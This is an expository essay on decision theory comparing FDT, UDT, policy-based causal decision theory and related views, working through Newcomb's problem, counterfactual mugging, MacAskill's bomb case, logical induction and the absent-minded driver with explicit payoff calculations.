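EDT and FDT give the same advice in these two problems but different advice in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion makes people like smoking and also causes cancer, but it doesn't compute anything about what a person will decide. So under FDT, an agent who considers smoking holds her probability of cancer fixed and smokes because she enjoys it. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by arguing that a causal theorist would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction, but wouldn't pay to commit herself to giving up smoking, because that would do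 nothing for her health. They conclude that there must be a real difference between a predictor and a lesion.

FDT also tells Parfit's hitchhiker to pay the driver. To reach that answer, she has to suppose, when she considers refusing, that her procedure outputs "refuse" wherever someone computes it, including in the driver's judgement back in the desert. Under that supposition he probably leaves her there, so she cannot treat her arrival in town as settled.

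In the simple form of FDT, the agent imagines changing only her procedure's output for the problem she faces, while in UDT 1.1 she imagines changing the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. This makes no difference if she faces only one possible situation, as in the standard Newcomb problem. But if copy 1 considers only what follows if her procedure outputs A for the number 1, she still needs to know what it outputs for the number 2, so FDT needs the same repair as UDT 1.0.

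A more serious difficulty, set out in Barnett's Oxford philosophy thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, is that FDT requires the agent to suppose something logically impossible. A function has exactly one output for a given input. If the agent's function in fact outputs *a*, then to evaluate *b* she must suppose that this same function outputs *b*, which is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,337. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so it follows both that choosing *b* would make her a billionaire and that it would ruin her. Without a rule for which consequences to count, FDT gives no advice.

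Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem rather than a philosophical one, since people reason sensibly about mathematical claims they are unsure of. For example, someone who has not yet done the sum can ask what the second calculator will show if the first one shows 7,337. Barnett grants this for the sake of argument, and points out that philosophers also lack an agreed analysis of causation, yet few people think this is fatal to CDT.

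The comparison with causation is imperfect. A causal theorist who supposes that she takes one box describes a world that could exist, and she has a rough idea of what would be the same in it. When someone supposes that a fixed function has another output, it is much less clear which other mathematical facts should stay the same. Soares and Fallenstein, who use the same idea in their version of UDT, admit that nobody has a satisfactory formal account. One can draw a graph with arrows for logical as well as causal connections, but they know of no general method for deciding where the arrows go.

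It can also be hard to tell whether a predictor computes the agent's function. One predictor might simulate her reasoning, while another might know only that she studies philosophy and that philosophy students usually take both boxes. Even if both were right 99% of the time, the first would be like the twin case and the second more like the lesion case. A real predictor might fall between them if, for example, it asked her friends how she talks about such puzzles. Applying FDT, unlike EDT, requires sorting predictors in this way.

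### Putting the policy in a causal graph

Barnett wants to keep the advice to one-box without impossible suppositions. The thesis defends *policy-based causal decision theory* (PCDT), which uses only ordinary causes.

The theory relies on causal graphs, in which dots stand for variables and arrows run from causes to effects. To work out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, one sets it to that value, ignores its own causes, and follows the arrows forward. In CDT, the variable that the agent sets is her act. Barnett adds a variable for her policy, with arrows to both her act and the prediction:

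policy → prediction → contents of the opaque box

policy → act

An agent who sets only her act leaves the prediction as it is, so two-boxing gains her $1,000. An agent who sets her policy changes the prediction as well, so one-boxing wins. The formulas differ only in what goes inside the brackets after "do", which marks the variable that she sets:

- CDT: Σₒ P(*o* | do(act = *a*)) × *u*(*o*)
- PCDT: Σₒ P(*o* | do(policy = "choose *a* in this problem")) × *u*(*o*)

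In these two formulas, *o* is an outcome rather than an observation. The agent's policy does not cause the smoking lesion, so under PCDT she should smoke, as she should under FDT and CDT.

A two-boxer will again object that it is too late for the agent to set her policy. Barnett replies that anyone who is free to choose an act in each problem is also free to choose a policy, since a policy is just a collection of such choices. On this view, when the agent takes one box, she also chooses to have been the kind of person who takes one box. The reply shows that her act settles what her policy *is*, but not that her act causes the earlier state that the predictor examined. A causal theorist will say that only such causation would matter. The graph helps to state this disagreement precisely but doesn't resolve it.

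If the policy is a physical thing in a causal graph, it must exist at some time and place. Barnett identifies it with the earliest physical thing that faithfully embodies the procedure the agent follows. For a computer program, this would be the original source code, even if someone wrote it on a napkin. The restriction to faithful embodiments rules out the initial state of a deterministic universe. One could infer every agent's policy from that state, but nobody would say that an agent controls it.

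Barnett illustrates the rule with two stories about how a pair of identical agents might come to face each other in a prisoner's dilemma:

- A professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that runs it.
- A professor writes "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and two students happen to build agents that run the same algorithm.

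In the whiteboard story, the algorithm on the board is the policy of both agents. Setting it changes what both do, so PCDT recommends cooperating. In the story about favourite theories, each agent's policy comes from the student who designed it and has no effect on the other agent, so PCDT recommends defecting. FDT recommends cooperating in both stories, because the agents compute the same function.

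An agent who follows PCDT must therefore know something about her origins. Two pairs of agents could be alike in every present respect, face the same payoffs, and be equally certain to match each other's choices, yet receive opposite advice because of what a professor once wrote. This is hard to accept for someone who thinks the certainty of a match is a reason to cooperate. A causal theorist might find it less strange, since she already thinks correlations matter only if they arise in the right way.

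The location of the policy also matters in a variant of the virus case. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code, but before he decides whether to attack, the agent can modify itself so that it can never pay. If *p* is the chance of an attack, CDT values the modification at −150*p* million and not modifying at −100*p* million, because the modification cannot affect what the researcher reads in the old code. CDT therefore recommends against it. Soares and Fallenstein think that a causal ranking of policies would fail in the same way, which is one reason they want logical connections in the graph. Barnett disagrees, because if the original code is the policy, then setting it changes both what the agent does and what the researcher reads, so PCDT recommends the modification and the researcher does not attack.

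PCDT must also deal with agents who may not have followed the best policy in the past. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to a woman. If she registered her interest last year, she gets a discount of $100. The best policy was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. But she can't remember whether she registered. If the probability that she did is *p*, joining now is worth

*p* × $50 − (1 − *p*) × $50 = $100*p* − $50,

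so she should join only if *p* is at least one half. A theory that told her to act as if she had followed the best policy all along would make her join even if she almost certainly forgot to register.

Barnett avoids this by treating two policies as the same if they prescribe the same act in the present problem. The agent then treats whether she registered as a fact about the past and assigns it a probability. This works for the gym case, but PCDT, as Barnett formulates it, therefore does not rank complete mappings. It would give the numbered copies no way to coordinate, for the same reason that UDT 1.0 gives them none.

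Barnett adds that when the agent scores her options, she must ignore anything she has observed since her policy came into existence. Otherwise, someone who saw a million in a transparent box would hold that fact fixed and take both boxes. PCDT is therefore updateless about this later evidence but lets the agent use the rest.

These theories, together with CDT and EDT, can be classified by what the agent imagines changing and what she lets change with it.

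| Theory | What she imagines changing | What changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her present act | The effects of the act |
| EDT | Her present act | Everything the act is evidence about |
| Cohesive theory, causal version | Her strategy for all decision problems | The effects of the strategy |
| Cohesive theory, evidential version | Her strategy for all decision problems | Everything the strategy is evidence about |
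| UDT 1.1 | Her mapping from observations to acts | Everything the mapping is evidence about |
| FDT | The output of her decision procedure | The behaviour of everything that computes the same function, and its effects |
| PCDT | The physical thing that first embodied her procedure | The effects of that thing |

One could also decline to choose between judging acts, strategies and decision procedures. All three have effects, and a pluralist can say that each is rational or irrational in its own sense. In Newcomb's problem, a rational procedure would then produce an irrational act. The pluralist can explain why both sides find their answer obvious, but the agent still has to decide whether to take one box or both.

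### An experiment with learning agents

Programmers have begun to build agents that rank policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested one on Newcomb's problem in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns from rewards, usually on the assumption that the environment responds to the program's actions, not to its policy.

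*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory for agents that cannot assign a probability to every possibility. Such an agent keeps a set of hypotheses and ranks each policy by its expected value under the hypothesis that is worst for that policy. Suppose it must choose between two slot machines, one with a chance of winning between 30% and 70% and the other with a chance between 40% and 80%. It chooses the second machine because the chance of winning there is at least 40%.

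When an observation rules out some possibilities, a standard agent discards them. An infra-Bayesian agent calculates how much its policy would have earned in those possibilities and keeps the amount as a fixed sum, called an *offset*. Suppose the agent in the transparent-box problem sees a full box. For the policy of taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty, the full box contributes 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the offset from the empty box is 0.01 × $1,000 = $10. For the policy of always taking both, the full box contributes $10,010 and the offset is $990. The totals are $990,010 and $11,000, the same as before the agent looked. Aryal and colleagues then rescale the results, much as a standard agent rescales its probabilities so that they add up to 1. Keeping the offset is meant to ensure that the agent's judgement after an observation agrees with its judgement beforehand.

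The Newcomb experiment itself used an opaque box and smaller prizes. The transparent box always held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent could choose any of a range of policies, each of which gave it some probability *p* of taking one box. The predictor read the policy, and his accuracy α varied from 0.5, which is pure guessing, to 1. He predicted one-boxing with probability

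*p* × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The expected reward is $10 times this probability, plus $1 times the probability 1 − *p* that the agent takes both boxes. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 therefore changes the expected reward by 10 × (2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.55. This is the same threshold Neal gives for a prize ten times as large as the sure one.

| Predictor's accuracy | Reward for always one-boxing | Reward for always two-boxing | Best one-boxing rate |
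|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 | 0% |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 | Any |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 | 100% |

Aryal and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 episodes and report that the agent consistently selected the best policy, which was always one-boxing when the accuracy was above 0.55 and always two-boxing when it was below.

But the agent did not have to discover any of this. Aryal and colleagues gave it the full table of rewards, the predictor's accuracy, and a model in which the prediction depends on the agent's policy. They note that it had nothing to learn, so it did not update its beliefs in this experiment, and the offset played no part. It also had no need to guard against a worst case, because it knew the whole set-up. An ordinary program that calculated each policy's expected reward from the same information would have made the same choices.

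Aryal and colleagues write that their agent chooses correctly and for the correct reason. Their experiment confirms that the program can carry out the four steps of policy evaluation, but it cannot show that policy evaluation is the right standard, since they scored the agent by the average reward of its policy. Two-boxers agree that one-boxing is the more profitable policy when a good predictor reads it.

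## From which beliefs should a policy be ranked?

Aryal and colleagues told their program how accurate the predictor was, so it did not have to choose a prior. But a person who ranks policies must decide which beliefs to take the probabilities from. In the standard Newcomb problem this choice rarely matters, because almost any reasonable set of beliefs from before the prediction favours one-boxing. It matters much more when the agent has learned something that rules out every possibility in which the best policy would benefit the agent.

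### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagined a reliable and completely honest predictor who tells an agent that he has just tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so he is asking her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay the $100 after tails. She had never heard of the game, and she will never meet him again.

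| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The table assumes a perfect predictor. If he is right with probability R about both kinds of people, the policy of paying is ahead by $5,000 × (2R − 1) − $50, so it ranks first whenever R is above 0.505.

If the agent had known about the game before the toss, CDT and EDT would both have recommended that she bind herself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses. But she learns of the game and the result at the same time, so she never has the chance to bind herself. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both theories then recommend refusing, while updateless decision theory recommends paying.

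Nesov also rules out one way of making the payment look worthwhile. On some interpretations of physics, everything that could happen does happen in some branch of reality, so the agent might think of another version of herself who is $10,000 richer. He therefore supposes that the coin lands tails in nearly all the branches, so that almost no version of her gets the $10,000.

A reader of Nesov's post offered a more ordinary comparison. A company is selling its last two lottery tickets for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. While the agent is out, her neighbour buys one for her. It loses, and he asks her for his $100 back. Another reader said that she owes him the money because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But she also has other reasons to repay him, since she has to go on living next to him and may want him to do the same again. Someone else questioned whether he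 would have kept the $10,000 if he had expected her not to repay him. Unless her winnings would have depended on her willingness to repay, the story lacks the feature that makes Nesov's case difficult.

The same structure can arise without anyone announcing a prediction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that it is high, and she loses *p*² dollars. If she always hides her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents each time. If she shows low cards and hides high ones, Bob works out that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing on low cards and $1 on high ones, an average of 50 cents. Hiding every card is the better policy, but once Alice has drawn a low card, she can save 25 cents by showing it. Hiding it would benefit her only if she had drawn a high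 card, and she didn't.

### Who receives the gain?

Abram Demski, who has developed several versions of updateless decision theory, distinguishes two kinds of gain from ranking policies by a prior. Sometimes the agent who carries out the policy can expect to be better off herself. In other cases, the gain goes only to versions of her in possibilities she no longer believes in by the time she acts. We can sort the earlier cases by what the agent herself receives.

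| Situation when she acts | Cost of following the best policy | What she receives in return |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, closed box | $1,000 | Probably $1,000,000 |
| Transparent boxes, second box full | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | $1,000 | Her life |
| A blackmailer has misjudged her and released his virus | $50 million | Nothing |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | $100 | Nothing |

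A two-boxer will dispute the first three rows, since the agent would keep the million or her life whatever she did next. But someone who accepts those rows can say that people who follow the policy are glad to have it. In the mugging, the agent who pays after tails has no reason to be glad, because given how the coin landed, she would have been $100 richer if her policy had always been to refuse.

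Someone could accept the first three rows and reject the last, without being arbitrary, by holding fixed everything that the agent's policy could not have influenced. The coin landed tails whatever her policy was, so she keeps that information and refuses to pay. The full box and the rescue were responses to her policy, so she does not treat them as settled, and she takes one box and pays the driver. This rule resembles Gauthier's comparison, under which she should drop a plan if carrying it out leaves her worse off than if she had never made it.

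But the rule does not sort cases by who gains. The blackmailer, too, chose to release his virus in response to the agent's policy, so the rule requires her to refuse, which loses her another $50 million and gains her nothing. If she gives in instead, reasoning that refusing benefits only a version of her whom nobody blackmailed, blackmailers who can predict her will attack more often. The rule is also dynamically inconsistent. Before the toss, an agent who follows it would pay up to $4,950 to bind herself to an act she will reject after tails.

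Writers on LessWrong have devised a symmetrical version of the mugging, in which the predictor asks her for $100 however the coin lands. He pays her $10,000 if she would have paid the $100 had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
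| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If the agent treats what she would have done after the other result as a separate fact, she refuses to pay however the coin lands, because refusing saves her $100, and she ends up with nothing. Always paying would have given her $9,900 in either case, so she can regret refusing without caring about an unreal version of herself. To get the money, she has to choose both entries together, or at least recognise that she reasons the same way after heads and after tails. The symmetrical case is therefore a good argument against considering only the act in front of her. It does not show that she should pay in Nesov's version, where she receives nothing after tails whatever her policy is.

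### Partial concern for what did not happen

An agent might also take a position between ignoring the lost $10,000 and counting it in full. Let *w* be the weight that she gives to what happens after heads once she knows that the coin landed tails. An agent who updates in the usual way has a *w* of 0, and an updateless agent has a *w* of 1. Since heads and tails were equally likely, she pays the $100 if

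*w* × (the prize after heads) > $100.

With a prize of $10,000, she pays if *w* is above 0.01, so even slight concern for the unreal possibility is enough. If the prize is only $101, the policy of paying is still worth 50 cents before the toss, so a fully updateless agent still pays, but anyone whose *w* is 0.99 or less refuses. The $101 version shows whether someone gives unreal possibilities their full weight or would pay in the original case only because the prize is so large.

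The middle position fits many people's reactions to the two versions, but it only narrows the conflict between the agent's earlier and later judgements. If *w* is 0.5, she wants to bind herself before the toss for any prize above $100, but after tails she pays only for prizes above $200. For prizes in between, she goes back on what she wanted, like the impatient agent who gives a delayed reward half its weight. It is also hard to see what could make 0.5 a better value for *w* than 0.3.

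### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case in which following the best policy kills the agent. She must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, long dead, simulated her choice. He put a bomb in the left box if he predicted that she would take the right one, and otherwise left that box empty. He makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. He also left a note in which he wrote that he had predicted she would take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice will not affect anyone else or any later prediction.

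CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking the left box, which contains the bomb. Suppose burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing D dollars. A policy of taking the left box then costs D ÷ 10²⁴ dollars on average and a policy of taking the right box costs $100, so the left-box policy ranks first unless D is above 10²⁶.

MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: if an agent is certain what each option will bring her, she should choose the one that brings her most. He thinks a similar principle holds for near-certainty, which matters if nobody should be completely certain of such things. An agent who leaves $1,000 beside a million she can see already violates the principle, but the violation is much more harmful in the bomb case.

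Wei Dai replied in a comment on MacAskill's critique that the case is ambiguous, because MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. This affects how the policies rank:

| Policy | Average cost if the simulated agent sees a bomb | Average cost if she sees no bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box whatever she sees | D ÷ 10²⁴ | D ÷ 10²⁴ |
| Take the right box whatever she sees | $100 | $100 |
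| Take the left box if it is empty, the right box if it has a bomb | About $100 | $100 ÷ 10²⁴ |

If the simulated agent sees an empty left box, the third policy is best. The real agent then knows that the predictor has made his one mistake, and even updateless decision theory recommends that she pay the $100. The theory recommends taking the left box and burning only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

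Dai thinks that a version of MacAskill's objection succeeds in that case. An agent who sees a bomb cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose she is selfish and cares only about whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, the left box will kill her. She should therefore take the right box. Updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it evaluates whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Dai considers this a problem for a theory about humans, who plausibly have such values, but not for a theory about artificial agents, which could have different ones. Another reader answered that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to the left box before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but thought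 that someone who had not done so could reasonably take the right box.

Demski defended the recommendation to take the left box. He compared the agent who burns to a gambler who makes a good bet, at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, and loses. He added that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it, and should judge those agents by how they do across that whole process. In MacAskill's story, almost nobody disposed to take the left box ever sees a bomb.

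The comparison with gambling is flawed because a gambler whose dice have landed has already lost her stake, whereas the agent in front of the bomb can still save her life for $100. She is more like a gambler who can take back her stake after seeing the dice. Demski could reply that nobody would offer such good odds to a person who would take her stake back. That is true, but it is a reason to want to be the kind of person who wouldn't, which both sides already accept.

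MacAskill also objects to ranking options by the agent's prior. Suppose an agent used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and learned that she prefers hummus. He argues that ranking by her prior would make her choose avocado. Demski convincingly answers that even by the prior, the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like more, just as the doctor's best policy is to follow the test result. Ranking by the prior goes against what she has learned only if her choice in one situation affects what happens in another.

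Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a related criticism using an example with lower stakes. A man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and nobody will blackmail the man again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to a man who has already been blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

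One defender answered that the man may be only the hypothetical version of himself whose behaviour the blackmailer is considering, and that if he refuses, he very probably is. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. This reply is strong if the blackmailer predicts people by studying their character, but weaker if he runs a detailed simulation, because a simulated man might be just as sure that he is real.

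Schwarz and his critics also measure success differently. The critics compare people who follow different theories and count the blackmail that refusers avoid. Schwarz prefers to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how each problem arose, and by that test selfish followers of CDT generally do better. Each test supports the side that uses it, as with Greene's experiments.

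*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests taking such recommendations out of decision theory. On this proposal, the agent in front of the bomb has a separate reason to take the left box, something like a reason to cooperate with her past self. The practical advice stays the same, but it may sound less strange, because people are used to the idea that cooperation can require sacrifice. The proposal still needs an account of what she owes a past self who never heard of the predictor and never asked anything of her.

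### Which earlier beliefs?

Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT should rank options by the prior *for the decision problem*, which in the mugging gives heads a probability of one half. This works for the puzzles so far, which include their own probabilities, but real-life decisions don't come with initial probabilities. A critic can also start the description of a case at a later point, as MacAskill does when he begins with a bomb that the agent can already see.

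Meacham considers three ways of interpreting the initial probabilities in his cohesive theory:

- They might be the first beliefs that the agent ever had. He finds this uncomfortable, because it seems arbitrary to use her first beliefs and not, say, her last.
- They might be her *ur-prior*, the probabilities that she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. He finds this more attractive.
- They might be the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation, as Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him.

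A further possibility is to use the beliefs she had when she first considered the question, since those are the beliefs with which she could have made a plan. To compare these standpoints, suppose that the predictor uses the result of an old coin toss, and that the ur-prior gives heads and tails equal probabilities. The advice then depends on when the agent learned that the coin had landed tails:

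| Beliefs used to rank the policies | She learns it just after hearing the rules | She learned it as a child | She has known it from her first moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her first beliefs | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Her ur-prior | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Her beliefs when she first considered the question | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

If an agent ranks policies using the beliefs she held when she first considered the question, her choice can depend on the order in which the predictor tells her things. She pays if he explains the rules before revealing the result, but refuses if he reveals the result first. Using the earliest beliefs she ever had avoids this problem, but makes her choice depend on which facts she happened to be born believing.

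Meacham gives the example of an agent who has always known what Newcomb's transparent boxes contain. Judged by her initial beliefs, taking both boxes is the better policy. She has never expected one-boxing to make her rich, so Meacham argues that one can't use the argument from wealth against her when she takes both.

Meacham considers an objection based on chances. Suppose the predictor works by a random process that is right 99.9% of the time. Given those chances, one-boxing is worth $999,000 on average and two-boxing only $2,000. Meacham answers that if the agent doesn't know the chances, the objection relies only on her ignorance. If she does know them, her first beliefs are faulty because they don't match what she takes the chances to be, and people with faulty beliefs can be expected to do badly. This is a good defence of the agent's decision theory, but it also counts against using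 her first beliefs as a standard. If those beliefs can be faulty, she needs some reason to rank her policies by them rather than by the beliefs she ought to have had.

The ur-prior supplies such a standard if a single ur-prior is correct for everybody, as objective Bayesians think. Subjective Bayesians think that different people can reasonably have different ones. If they are right, two people with the same evidence and the same aims can face the same predictor, and one should pay while the other should refuse.

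A reader of Nesov's post showed that the ranking of policies depends on the prior by inventing a second being, No-mega. No-mega never asks for anything. He gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay in the mugging, and nothing to people who would pay. Let *p* be the prior probability that the agent will meet No-mega, and 1 − *p* the probability that she will meet Nesov's predictor. A policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying ranks first only if *p* is below 99/299, or about 0.33.

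| Prior probability of meeting No-mega | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| 0.1 | $4,455 | $1,000 | Pay |
| 0.5 | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |

Several readers objected that once the agent has met Nesov's predictor, she can forget about No-mega. That is correct if she updates on the meeting, but then she should also update on how the coin landed, and refuse to pay. If she does not update, No-mega still matters, because he responds to what she would do in her present situation. Another reader thought she should give him little weight because there could just as easily be a third being who cancels him out. This may be reasonable, but it is a claim about the ur-prior, and she could hardly test it, since her evidence now shows that she has met neither of them.

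Some cases require the agent to set aside even the knowledge that she exists. In an example from Schwarz, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he might never have been born. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with children 10, and never existing 0. If *q* is the probability that he would not exist had FDT recommended childlessness, that recommendation is worth 100 × (1 − *q*), so FDT recommends having children whenever *q* is above 0.9. A causal theorist in his position would take his own existence as given and remain childless.

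A commenter replied that the story leads to an infinite regress, because the father would have had to reason about the grandfather, and so on. If the predictions are perfect, no first member of the family would have had a reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he did not mean the match between father and son to be perfect, and that he saw no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in this case. They are more likely to be born, but that counts as a benefit to a person only if he ranks policies from a standpoint before his own birth.

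### When the early standpoint knows too little mathematics

In these cases the agent doesn't know certain facts about coins, boxes and ancestors, but she can also be ignorant of mathematical facts. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π, treating an odd digit as tails and an even one as heads. The digit is odd, and he asks her for $100.

In standard probability theory, every mathematical truth has probability 1. An ideal reasoner would therefore be certain from the start that the digit is odd, and a policy of paying would be worth −$100 from any standpoint. A person who has not calculated the digit might consider odd and even equally likely, in which case the policy is worth $4,950. Her ignorance lets her rank policies while the question is still open for her, but she can lose that standpoint just by calculating the digit.

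To describe such a person, we need probabilities for statements that she has not yet proved or disproved. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains one method, called *logical induction*, which treats mathematical statements as shares in a market. A statement's price on day *n* is its probability on that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems. The method is defined by the condition that no trader with limited computing time and a limited amount at risk can make unlimited profits from the prices. Early prices can be very crude, but they improve as the market runs.

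Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses such a market to rank policies. Suppose the agent has time to run it for *n* steps. She proceeds as follows:

1. She runs the market for a much smaller number of steps, *f*(*n*), such as the logarithm of *n*.
2. Using the prices at that point, she chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy is a program that turns the final prices into an act.
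3. She runs the market for the full *n* steps.
4. She applies the policy to the final prices.

If *n* is a million, its base-2 logarithm is about 20, so she chooses her policy after 20 steps and uses the other 999,980 to work out what that policy requires. She pays the predictor if 20 steps are too few to calculate the digit but enough to understand the game.

The method also helps an agent who can out-think the predictor. In *Agent Simulates Predictor*, she has enough computing time to work out what Newcomb's predictor did before she chooses. If she used this knowledge in the usual way, she would take both boxes, and the predictor, expecting this, would leave the opaque box empty. If she chooses her policy early enough, he can follow that part of her reasoning and see that she will take one box, so he fills it. She gets the million herself in this problem, whereas in the mugging she pays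 for a possibility that she later finds to be mathematically impossible.

The result depends on when she chooses her policy. If *f* grows slowly, she can remain ignorant of easier mathematical facts and so pay in more versions of the mugging, but she chooses with worse beliefs. If *f* grows quickly, her beliefs are better, but she may already know the digit. Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it gives no guidance about how to choose *f*.

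To get round the problem, one reader suggested looking for muggings at the very start and deciding immediately what to do about them. Demski answered that the earliest prices would not be good enough for recognising a mugging or working out a sensible response. Another reader proposed using an early stage of the market to decide how a later stage should choose the policy. Martín Soto replied that this would still require a decision at the earliest stage, based on very poor information. According to Soto, no general method can find the point at which an agent has learned enough but has not yet learned what she meant to ignore, unless she already knows which facts she wants to learn or happens to start with the right prior.

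*Embedded Agency* also points out that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise, as it could with an ideal prior that included all the possibilities from the start. Someone who first hears of Nesov's predictor today may have had no earlier beliefs about such beings. To rank her policies from an earlier standpoint, she has to use what she knows now to work out what she would have believed if she had thought of such beings then.

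Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, accepts that an agent who only wants to maximise expected value by a given prior should be updateless. But he thinks such agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they can get stuck with a policy based on a mistaken early belief. Suppose two people must divide $100 and get nothing if their demands add up to more. Each starts out sure that the other will settle for $30, and adopts a policy of demanding $70 whatever she later learns. When they meet, each can see that the other will not give way. An agent who updated would now ask for $30, but both keep to their policies and get nothing. A better prior would have prevented this, but they would have had to learn about each other first to recognise which prior was better.

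## Can an agent who judges each decision at its own time still reach the best policy?

An agent who updates her beliefs and judges each act when its time comes would not get stuck like Soto's two bargainers, but if she follows CDT, she seems bound to miss the million in Newcomb's problem. Some writers think she can still get it. They argue that she has misjudged where she might be, and that once she corrects this, the best policy also looks best to her at the moment of choice. The idea grew out of a puzzle about a forgetful driver that involves no predictor.

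### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first exit, he reaches a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that at either one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other. He cannot leave himself a note.

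His policy must therefore treat both exits in the same way. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but he can do better by leaving it to chance. Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit, with a fresh random draw each time. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the policy is worth

V(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

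This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit, as he always knew he would, and he still wants the same things. If he made the trip many times with *p* = 2/3, he would reach the second exit twice for every three times he reached the first, so he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first exit now. For any *p*, this *frequency rule* gives the first exit a probability of 1/(1 + *p*).

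He then reconsiders his plan. Let *r* be a new probability of continuing, which he would use here and at the next exit, if there is one. Its expected value is

3/5 × (4*r* − 3*r*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*r*).

If he keeps to *r* = 2/3, his expected payoff is 1.6. The best choice is *r* = 1/3, which raises it to 1.8, so he wants to leave the highway more often than he planned. Yet in the bar he would have valued a policy of continuing with probability 1/3 at only 1.

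Piccione and Rubinstein find the puzzle even sharper if the driver cannot randomise. His best plan is then to continue at both exits, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving has an expected value of 2. But if he reasons this way at every exit, he would have left at the first one, so he must be at the first exit now and should continue.

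A driver who resets the probability for both exits is content with his plan only if he continues with probability 4/9. That policy is worth about 1.19, which is less than the best policy, so the best policy fails his test. The proof that the best policy and the best decision agree assumed an agent who does not forget, and the driver's case shows how the two can differ without that assumption.

### Controlling one exit at a time

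Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny any inconsistency. At either exit, he can decide only what to do at that exit. He knows the same reasoning will apply at the other exit, but he has to take what he does there as given.

Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first.

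- Leaving now pays 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so it is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing now pays 1 at the second exit. At the first, it takes him to the second, where he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. It is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. A policy is *stable* if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to act differently on any single occasion. Here 2/3 is the only stable probability. If the driver expected to continue more often, he would prefer to leave now, and if he expected to continue less often, he would prefer to continue.

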